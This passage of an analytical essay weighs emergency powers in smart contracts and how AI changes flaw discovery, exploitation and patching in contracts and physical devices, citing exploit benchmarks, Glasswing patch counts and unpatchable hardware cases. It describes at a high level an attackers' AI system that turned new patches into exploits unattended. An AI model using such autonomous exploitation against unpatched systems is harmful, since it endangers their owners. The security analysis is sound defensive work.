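These powers are more common than talk of immutability suggests. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains by the exchange Bybit, which found that 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add the ability with minor changes. VeChain, which Bybit named, objected that its blocklist came from a 2019 community vote, not from a hidden administrator's key. The effect on a blocked account is the same, but a power that requires a vote is much harder for one thief or official to misuse.

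### Exchanging code risk for key risk

In October 2024, attackers compromised the hardware wallets of developers at Radiant Capital, a DeFi lender, and used the privileged control they gained to take about $50 million without needing a flaw in the code. Just under two hours after the theft began, Radiant's council also used privileged control to stop it on three networks with a pause.

Published loss figures may overstate the benefit of immutability. In CertiK's and Hacken's counts for 2026, stolen keys and compromised systems caused three to eight times the losses that flawed code did, but many of the keys had nothing to do with upgrading a contract. The thieves who robbed KelpDAO deceived an outside verifier, and would have succeeded even if KelpDAO's code had been immutable.

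The totals also leave out thefts that developers prevented by fixing flaws. For example, the three 2022 flaws for which Wormhole and Aurora paid large bounties endangered at least $1 billion in total before developers fixed them. Nobody knows how many of those flaws a thief would have found, but a fair comparison would need to count such repairs and divide losses by the amount of money in each kind of contract.

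Elem and Talmon offer a model for deciding whether a project should have an emergency power. The expected cost is

C + Σ Pr(h) × (T × D(h) + B)

where C is the cost of users trusting the project less because the power exists, Pr(h) is the probability of an attack of type h, T is the time needed to stop it, D(h) is the damage per unit of time, and B is the disruption to everyone else. They estimate C from a project's market value and the tone of forum posts, using software that scored 271 posts as positive or negative. The average came out at +0.028 on a scale from −1 to +1, which is practically neutral. Elem and Talmon themselves describe C and B as aids to thinking and not as quantities a developer can measure confidently. The model also has no separate term for a stolen key, which is the danger that the loss figures suggest is largest.

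A simpler rule puts that danger first. Let a be the chance in a given year that a thief exploits a flaw in the code, and f the share of the loss that the power would prevent. Let b be the chance that someone steals or abuses the key, and g the share of the money they could take with it. The power lowers expected losses if

a × f > b × g

With an upgrade key, g is 1. If a is 5%, as in the earlier race model, and f is the 38% that Elem and Talmon found for small groups of key holders, the key is worth having only if b, the chance of losing control of it, is below 1.9% a year. If AI makes attackers ten times faster, a rises to 39% and the limit for b rises to about 15%. Better AI attackers therefore strengthen the case for being able to repair code, unless AI also makes keys much easier to steal. That might happen, since the Binance thieves got in partly through an internal AI tool. Nobody has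 good estimates of either rate.

With a pause key, g can be close to zero. Lido designed one of its emergency controls so that a thief with the keys could, at worst, suspend withdrawals for 14 days. When g is that low, even a pause that saves only 10% of the money is worth having, provided the pause can't do lasting harm. Balancer's contributors worried that an outsider might coerce the key holders into pausing pools permanently. They partly addressed this by ensuring that any pause still in force at the end of the four years expires within six months.

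This favors giving a few people only the power to stop things quickly, and leaving upgrades to a larger, slower group. Elem and Talmon similarly recommend committees with limited mandates, although their evidence for committees comes from nine cases.

### Safeguards that need no later repair

If a contract's developers want no emergency powers, they have to rely on getting the code right before deployment or on limits built into it.

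A machine-checked proof offers the strongest assurance because it establishes that code has a stated property for every possible input, whereas a test tries only some inputs. In 2022 Certora proved that users' shares in Balancer's stable pools never add up to more than the recorded total, and that nobody can create shares without adding assets. Both properties held, but they didn't prevent the theft because neither constrained the rounding of individual trades. Certora had also simplified the pricing arithmetic to make the proofs manageable, and the error was in that arithmetic. Certora now says a third property would have caught the flaw: swapping one token for another and back should never leave a trader with more than they started with.

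AI may make proofs much easier to produce, but people still have to choose what to prove and look beyond the contract. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) points out that KelpDAO's contract worked exactly as its developers had designed it. A proof that it released tokens only on the verifier's approval would have been correct but would not have prevented the loss.

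AI review before launch is cheap but misses many flaws. In Huang and colleagues' test, the agent with the highest detection score cost $1.30 per contract. It scored 37.5% overall and 27.9% on the hardest cases. If a search before deployment catches 37.5% of flaws, the ten-year risk for an immutable contract facing the faster attackers in the race model falls from over 99% to about 62%. Newer models probably do better, though AI review missed the Coldcard flaw.

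According to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), the company reported Balancer's rounding error in October 2021, in a kind of pool related to the composable pools. It could not determine whether anyone could exploit the error, and recorded the severity as "undetermined". When it reviewed the composable pools the next year, the arithmetic library was outside the agreed scope, and version 6 went live in 2024 with the same error. Since finding the error was not the main difficulty, an AI agent that can write and test attacks might have been more useful for determining whether the error was exploitable than for searching the code again.

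Trail of Bits also recommends limits on how fast money can leave and delays before important changes, but gives no figures on the losses they prevent. If a contract releases at most 10% of its balance a day and defenders stop a thief after two hours, the thief gets less than 1%. The Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days, and the same limit would have let out almost half the balance in that time. In an immutable contract that nobody can pause, the limit also slows the owners' withdrawals, so they have to compete with the thief for each day's allowance.

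Delays also help only if someone acts before they end. The DAO's waiting period worked because the fork came before the period ended, but 25 days of public warning did not save Formation.Fi.

Caps on deposits limit the damage from an attack even if nobody notices it. In Elem and Talmon's data, fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the $9.60 billion in total losses, or $7.7 billion. If no theft could have exceeded $50 million, those incidents would have cost at most $2.5 billion, and total losses would have been less than half as large. This assumes that depositors would not have put the rest of their money into other contracts with the same flaw. A cap on each contract does not limit the total a thief can take through a flaw that many contracts share. Balancer's users had spread their money over many pools, and the attackers drained pools on nine networks. Bankless noted that a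 tracking site listed 27 separate copies of Balancer's code, most of them holding little money.

Planned retirement would reduce the risk from old contracts, which are the most exposed to better AI. Balancer's experience in 2023 suggests that most depositors will leave when developers warn them of a specific danger, but tend to stay otherwise. Balancer's plan in 2024 to stop creating version 5 pools did not protect the money already in them. In the original design, the ability to pause the pools expired, but the pools themselves did not. Developers could instead give a contract an expiry date by fixing a date in its code after which it accepts only withdrawals. Nobody would need to hold a key for this. After that date, a flaw in trading or lending would be harmless, but a flaw in the withdrawal function would still be dangerous.

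## From patchable software to devices that cannot be repaired

Developers can patch most software at any time, and AI can help them write the patch as well as find the flaw. This makes browsers and web applications a useful comparison for immutable contracts. But patches don't always reach users quickly, and the longer they take, the more patchable software resembles unpatchable software. Many physical devices fall between the two, and a few run code that, like an immutable contract's, can't be changed.

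### Finding, exploiting and patching the same flaws

Tests of AI on smart contracts usually use different flaws for finding, exploiting and patching, which makes the scores hard to compare. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem for ordinary software by setting up 25 real systems and using the same 40 flaws for all three tasks. Each flaw had earned someone a bounty of $10 to $30,485.

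The detection task required an agent to find a flaw without hints and write an attack that worked on the current version of the program but failed on a corrected one. In the exploit task, the agent received the original bounty report and had to carry out a particular attack. In the patch task, it received details of the flaw and had to change the code so that the attack failed but the program otherwise still worked. Agents had up to three attempts at each task.

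| Agent | Found | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| The researchers' own agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The three commercial coding agents were much better at patching than at exploiting. This seems to come more from the software around the model than from the model itself, since both agents in the last two rows ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the commercial one patched more flaws and exploited fewer. Zhang and colleagues think commercial agents are better at patching because companies build them to write and edit code.

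Refusals may explain some of the gap. Codex with o3 refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time, which probably lowered its attack scores more than its patching score. But Claude Code never refused and still did 30 percentage points better at patching. The patching scores may also be somewhat too high, because a patch could break something that the researchers' checks did not cover. In CyberChainBench, which had stricter checks, agents scored much lower on patching.

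Even so, these results are good news for anyone whose software can be patched. The agents had more trouble finding flaws than fixing them, and the best could repair nine out of ten once they had a description.

### Exploits for flaws that already have patches

The agents in BountyBench date from early 2025. Two tests published in May 2026 measured how well newer models could turn a known flaw into a working attack.

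In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested AI models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, with the browser's usual defenses on. Claude Mythos Preview gained full control of the program in 18 cases. The best publicly available model, GPT-5.5, did so in one, and only when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding software. Cheng and colleagues also counted a second set of runs, in which the test software prompted models not to stop early, and this raised Mythos Preview's total to 21.

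*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux operating system. With a two-hour limit and the standard defenses off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). Claude Opus 4.6, released only a few months earlier, exploited 15. Turning the defenses on lowered the success rates substantially, but not to zero.

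These figures are already out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which has a perfect score on ExploitBench, reached 42.4% on ExploitGym. To limit the effect of memorization, the company also built a version of ExploitBench from flaws that came to light between June and August 2026, and it reports that Astra scored 39.0% on that version. Memorization may account for much of the drop from 100%, though the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit.

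Every flaw in the two original tests already had a patch. For patchable software, a high score therefore means danger mainly for people who have not yet installed the patches, but if a system has no patches, everyone who uses it is in danger.

### How many AI-found flaws developers have fixed

The largest record of AI vulnerability discovery in patchable software comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Companies and other organizations use Mythos Preview to search their own software, and Anthropic searches widely used open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Figures are public only for the open-source searches.

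The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from a notice that the security project Openwall (2026) quoted at the time. The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as reported in KIberblick's German analysis *Glasswing* (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
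| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched reports doubled, but the backlog also grew. Between the two dates, the number of new reports for every new patch was

(5,087 − 1,596) / (629 − 97) = 6.6

and the number of reports without a patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Not all of those reports describe real flaws. In its dashboard notes, Anthropic (2026) defines the first row of the table as everything Claude suspected, before anyone had checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94.2%, but the confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. By May, Anthropic had also sent 1,129 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them.

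Curl's experience suggests that unchecked reports are much less reliable. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's developers had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. One well-tested project may not be typical, but the 94.2% figure doesn't apply to every report from Anthropic.

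VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, judges the same program more harshly, counting only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. KIberblick attributes the difference to Anthropic keeping two sets of records. The public ledger has 217 entries marked "fixed", while the dashboard counts every finding for which a patch has appeared. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed the same mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. By the dashboard's count, developers fixed 208 more flaws in the two months since. That figure is probably closer to the truth, since maintainers often release a patch without announcing it, but outsiders cannot check most of these fixes yet.

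VulnCheck also seems to have misread the rise in duplicates, from two in September to well over 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. The dashboard's notes define these duplicates as findings that matched another of Anthropic's own. Garrity's count of 18 flaws that developers had already patched when Anthropic reported them is better evidence of rediscovery.

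In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover the flaws that had been patched by then, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones it had reported. It did not yet include the slow cases, so the true average must be longer. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write the patches.

Organizations that search their own code have done much better at fixing flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox after testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to customers being able to fix their own code directly. AI has therefore sped up repair most where the finder and the person responsible for the code work for the same organization. In open-source software, the finder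 has to persuade a busy maintainer they don't know to fix the flaw, and many smart contracts have no one who can fix it.

The backlog does not seem to have led to many attacks so far. VulnCheck has tracked 442 cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic and knows of attacks using only two. This is mildly reassuring, but the count covers only flaws in public catalogs, and investigators can miss attacks.

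### Attackers who start from the patch

Attackers can also locate a flaw by comparing the code before and after it is patched. People have done this by hand for decades. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes a group that had automated it.

Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes an attackers' system that Google's researchers found on a server left open to the internet, together with data stolen from victims. The system ran several AI models that watched for new patches to popular web software, worked out what each patch had corrected, and attacked sites that still ran the old version. Nobody had to approve the individual steps. Two months earlier, Google had reported that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous system of this kind used against real targets. Google thinks attackers may find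 that exploiting patched flaws is a more efficient use of AI than searching for zero-days.

Attacks can now begin within days of a flaw's announcement. When two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing office printers, became public in late summer 2026, security researchers used AI models to write working exploits within a day. Four days after the announcement, attackers began a campaign that reached hundreds of organizations. The monitoring company GreyNoise believes the attackers also used AI models.

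The effect depends on how quickly people install patches. Suppose, as an illustration, that half of the remaining users install a patch in each period of h days. The share still exposed t days after its release is then

0.5^(t/h)

| Half of users install within | Exposed if attacks start after 60 days | After 4 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | under 1% | 67% | 91% |
| 30 days | 25% | 91% | 98% |
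| 180 days | 79% | 98% | over 99% |
| Never (no patch) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When attackers needed two months, nearly all users who patched within weeks were safe by the time attacks began. If attackers need a day, most of those users are still exposed when attacks begin, and as a group they are almost as vulnerable at that point as people with no patch. Slow patchers lose less from the change because they had little protection before, but they remain exposed for longer, and owners of unpatchable systems remain exposed indefinitely.

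The same problem led the developers of Zcash and Core Lightning to hide what their patches fixed. Automatic updates are a better remedy where they are possible, since they shorten h itself, but many devices don't have them.

### Devices with slow repair or none

A manufacturer can write a patch for a pacemaker, but patients may not be able to install it themselves. In 2017 Abbott released corrected software for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The update took roughly three minutes, but each patient had to visit a clinic for it because of a small risk that the device would malfunction. Some patients and their doctors could reasonably decide that the flaw was less dangerous than the update.

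The controllers that run factories, power stations and water plants often stay in use for decades. Updating one may mean stopping the machinery it controls, so operators wait for planned maintenance. They also test updates first, since a faulty patch can do as much damage as an attacker. This caution helps explain the long gaps RAND found between updates to industrial systems, and many operators take even longer to install the updates.

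Operators can send new software to most modern satellites by radio. If an update cuts off communication, nobody can go up and restart the satellite, so operators change as little as they can. They cannot replace a flawed chip in orbit.

Home routers are usually easy to patch while the manufacturer supports them. Once support ends, the code can still be changed, but nobody writes fixes. An unsupported router is much like an upgradeable smart contract whose key holder has disappeared. In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were taking over unsupported routers and advised owners to replace them.

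The startup code that the factory builds permanently into a processor cannot be repaired at all. A phone or computer runs this small program first to check that the rest of its software is genuine. Manufacturers make the program unchangeable so that attackers cannot alter it, which is also why developers make smart contracts immutable, but any error in it then remains for the life of the chip.

### Three flaws that no ordinary patch could remove

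In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in the permanent startup code of Apple's chips. It affected hundreds of millions of iPhones, from the 4S, released in 2011, to the X, released in 2017. Someone holding the phone could connect it to a computer and run unapproved software on it, but the exploit did not work over the internet. Its effect disappeared when the phone restarted, and on most of the affected models the owner's passcode still protected the stored data.

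The only full remedy was a device with a different chip. Apple had corrected the flaw in the processors of its 2018 iPhones, so phones without it were on sale a year before it became public. But Apple kept selling devices with older chips, including an iPod touch that it did not discontinue until May 2022. Owners of affected phones replaced them on their usual schedule, and most had probably never heard of checkm8.

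According to axi0mX, the error in the permanent code was found by studying a patch Apple made in 2018, which corrected the same error in related startup software that could be updated. Fixing a flaw in one copy of some code may therefore reveal it in every copy that cannot be updated. Likewise, a project that fixes a flaw in its new contracts may expose users who still have money in the old ones.

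ROCA, the second case, was a flaw in how security chips made by the German company Infineon created secret keys. The keys were less random than they should have been. Researchers, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, showed in 2017 that someone with only the public half of a key could calculate the private half. They estimated that this would cost tens of thousands of dollars for a key of a common length. The flaw affected laptops, access cards and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, which people use to sign documents and identify themselves online.

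Infineon learned of the problem in February 2017 and the Estonian government at the end of August. In early November, Estonia suspended the affected certificates, the electronic records that make a card's keys valid. It did not have to replace all the cards, because the cards could also create a different kind of key using code without the flaw. Owners could switch to the new keys over the internet or at a government office until the end of March 2018, 13 months after the first report. The faulty function stayed on the cards, but nobody needed it any more. The MISO rescuers did something similar when they used an ordinary function of the contract to end the auction.

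The third case is the recall of certain older Medtronic insulin pumps. In June 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that someone nearby could connect to the pumps by radio and change how much insulin they delivered. Too much or too little can be fatal. Medtronic could not adequately correct the pumps with new software, so it recalled them and offered newer models. It had identified about 4,000 US patients who might still be using them, and the agency knew of no confirmed injuries.

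Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed at a conference in 2011 that he could interfere with his own pump by radio. The recall came eight years later. Some patients did not want the replacement. They had sought out the old pumps because the open radio connection let them build their own automatic insulin systems, which the newer models prevented. Depositors who ignore a warning to leave an old contract may also have reasons for staying, though presumably weaker ones.

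People, not AI, found all three of these flaws. The harm investigators could confirm was small in each case, partly because exploiting the flaws required physical presence or a lot of money, but the remedies were still slow.

### AI and the software inside devices

There is less public evidence about AI and device software than about AI and browsers or contracts. Some of it concerns code that devices share with other computers. In May 2025 the researcher Sean Heelan reported that OpenAI's o3 had found a previously unknown flaw in part of Linux, which runs many home routers as well as servers. The model was unreliable, and when Heelan tested it on a similar flaw he already knew about, it found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. A year later, in Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 wrote working attacks for 22 of 193 known Linux flaws and Mythos Preview for 12.

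Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic, an attacker could have exploited the flaw to make a fake copy of a bank's website look genuine. The library's developers have patched it, but the patch protects a device only after the manufacturer includes it in an update and the owner installs that update. Neither is likely for a device past its support date. There seems to be no public count of devices that still have the old version.

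The most direct evidence comes from FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular that uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Depending on the task, a model must find a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic setting. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
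| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The increase is large for a single generation of models. Astra also did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels, which presumably reflect what people find hard, are a poor guide to what a model can do. The published percentages do not separate hardware from software, so most of the progress may have been in software.

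Unlike smart contracts, devices are hard to copy for testing, which gives them some protection. Someone usually has to buy a device, extract its software and build a simulation that behaves like the real hardware, or else test on the device itself and risk breaking it. Better AI will reduce some of this work, but a pacemaker will still be harder to copy than a ledger.

### Devices and smart contracts compared

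How far the evidence from smart contracts applies to a given device depends on seven differences.

| | Smart contracts | Devices | Effect on device owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | Anyone can read at least the compiled code | Often secret until someone extracts it | Slows attackers and outside researchers alike |
| Remote access | Anyone can send a request | Ranges from the open internet to a cable | Safer, except for devices that are always online |
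| Direct profit | A successful attack pays at once | The attacker needs a buyer or someone to extort | Safer from thieves, less so from governments |
| Visible attacks | The ledger records every theft | An attack may leave no trace | Less safe |
| Identifiable owner | Developers may be anonymous | A named company made the device | Safer while the company supports it |
| Possible replacement | New code is cheap, but users must move | New hardware costs money and takes time | Usually less safe |
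| Reversible harm | Thieves and issuers sometimes return the money | Owners can reset a router but not undo an injury | Depends on the device |

The lack of direct profit in attacking devices is probably their owners' best protection. In Gervais and Zhou's break-even formula, an attacker on a device turns a smaller share of the damage into profit and pays more for each search, so a flaw must be worth much more before searching for it is profitable. This argument applies to criminals who want money, but not to a government that wants to listen to a phone or stop a power station, since the information or the damage is itself the reward.

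Contracts do have one advantage over devices, which is that attacks on them are easier to see. The theft from Balancer was public knowledge within hours, and this helped defenders save tens of millions of dollars. A signature forged using the ROCA flaw would have passed as valid, so the forgery could have gone unnoticed. The absence of known attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a device than for a contract that still holds its money.

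When a device has a named manufacturer, a finder knows whom to tell and regulators know whom to hold responsible. Working out whom to tell was the main difficulty in the Lien rescue. But having a named manufacturer helps less than it seems to, because the manufacturer often does not know who has the devices. Medtronic had to work with distributors and doctors to find its patients. A contract's ledger, by contrast, shows which accounts have money at risk, though not who owns them.

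Once someone has extracted a device's software, keeping the source code secret probably protects it little better than it protects a contract.

These differences suggest that the record of smart contracts is most relevant to unsupported routers and similar equipment. They are always online, millions of them run the same code, and criminals make money by renting out access to them. The record is least relevant to flaws like checkm8, which an attacker has to exploit one phone at a time. Medical devices are in between, because few criminals have a reason to attack them but the harm may be impossible to reverse.

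### Searching before the design is permanent

Replacing hardware is slow and expensive, so device makers have even more to gain than smart contract developers from finding flaws early. The clearest example so far is a design that was never used in a device.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, which may one day break today's schemes. Digital signatures prove that a message or software update comes from its claimed sender. Such standards tend to last for decades, and manufacturers also build signature checks into permanent startup code, where the scheme cannot be replaced.

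Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding a serious problem. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Reducing a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the number of steps an attacker needs by a factor of 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

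HAWK's weakness was found before the design was deployed, so nobody had to recall a card, visit a clinic or buy a new phone. ROCA also made keys easier to break than their length implied, but people found it only after the affected chips had spread around the world. Moving the Estonian cards to new keys took more than a year. The comparison is a little unfair to ROCA's discoverers, because Infineon had kept its method secret, while anyone could examine HAWK's design. That difference is a reason to publish a design before making it permanent.

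A $100,000 search would be excessive for most smart contracts, which hold less than that. For a chip that will go into a hundred million phones, it comes to a tenth of a cent per phone. Chipmakers already spend heavily on checking designs because manufacturing errors are expensive. Repeating the search with each new AI model until the design goes to the factory would add little to that spending.

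### How long the law requires support

Using AI to find vulnerabilities before launch won't help devices already in use. For those, the main question is how long somebody has to keep fixing them. Until recently, manufacturers could largely decide this for themselves.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, covers most products sold in the EU that contain software. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must fix flaws for as long as people can be expected to use the product, which means at least five years unless the product has a shorter life. They must tell buyers the month and year support ends, and keep each security update available for at least ten years after its release. Since September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

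The Act's reporting duty extends to products sold before December 2027, but its duty to provide fixes generally does not. A manufacturer may therefore have to report an attack on an old router without having to fix the flaw it exploited. Attackers can keep searching old products with newer AI, so risk is rising most for the products that manufacturers don't have to fix.

Medical devices and cars are exempt because they have their own rules. In the United States, a 2023 law requires manufacturers seeking approval for new connected medical devices to show how they will find and fix flaws. Since 2024, Britain has required makers of connected consumer products to state how long they will provide security updates, but it sets no minimum, so a company can comply by stating a short period.

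The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to be designed, where applicable, so that updates can correct their flaws. Updates cannot change permanent code, so this requirement gives manufacturers a reason to keep that code small. A few thousand lines of startup code are also much easier to search thoroughly for flaws than a whole operating system.

The Act also encourages manufacturers to release their source code when support ends, so that others can maintain the product. This used to have limited value because few volunteers would repair an abandoned router. If agents can now patch most flaws once somebody has described them, as they did in BountyBench, volunteers would have much less work to do. But attackers could read the same code, and many owners would never install a patch from a stranger.
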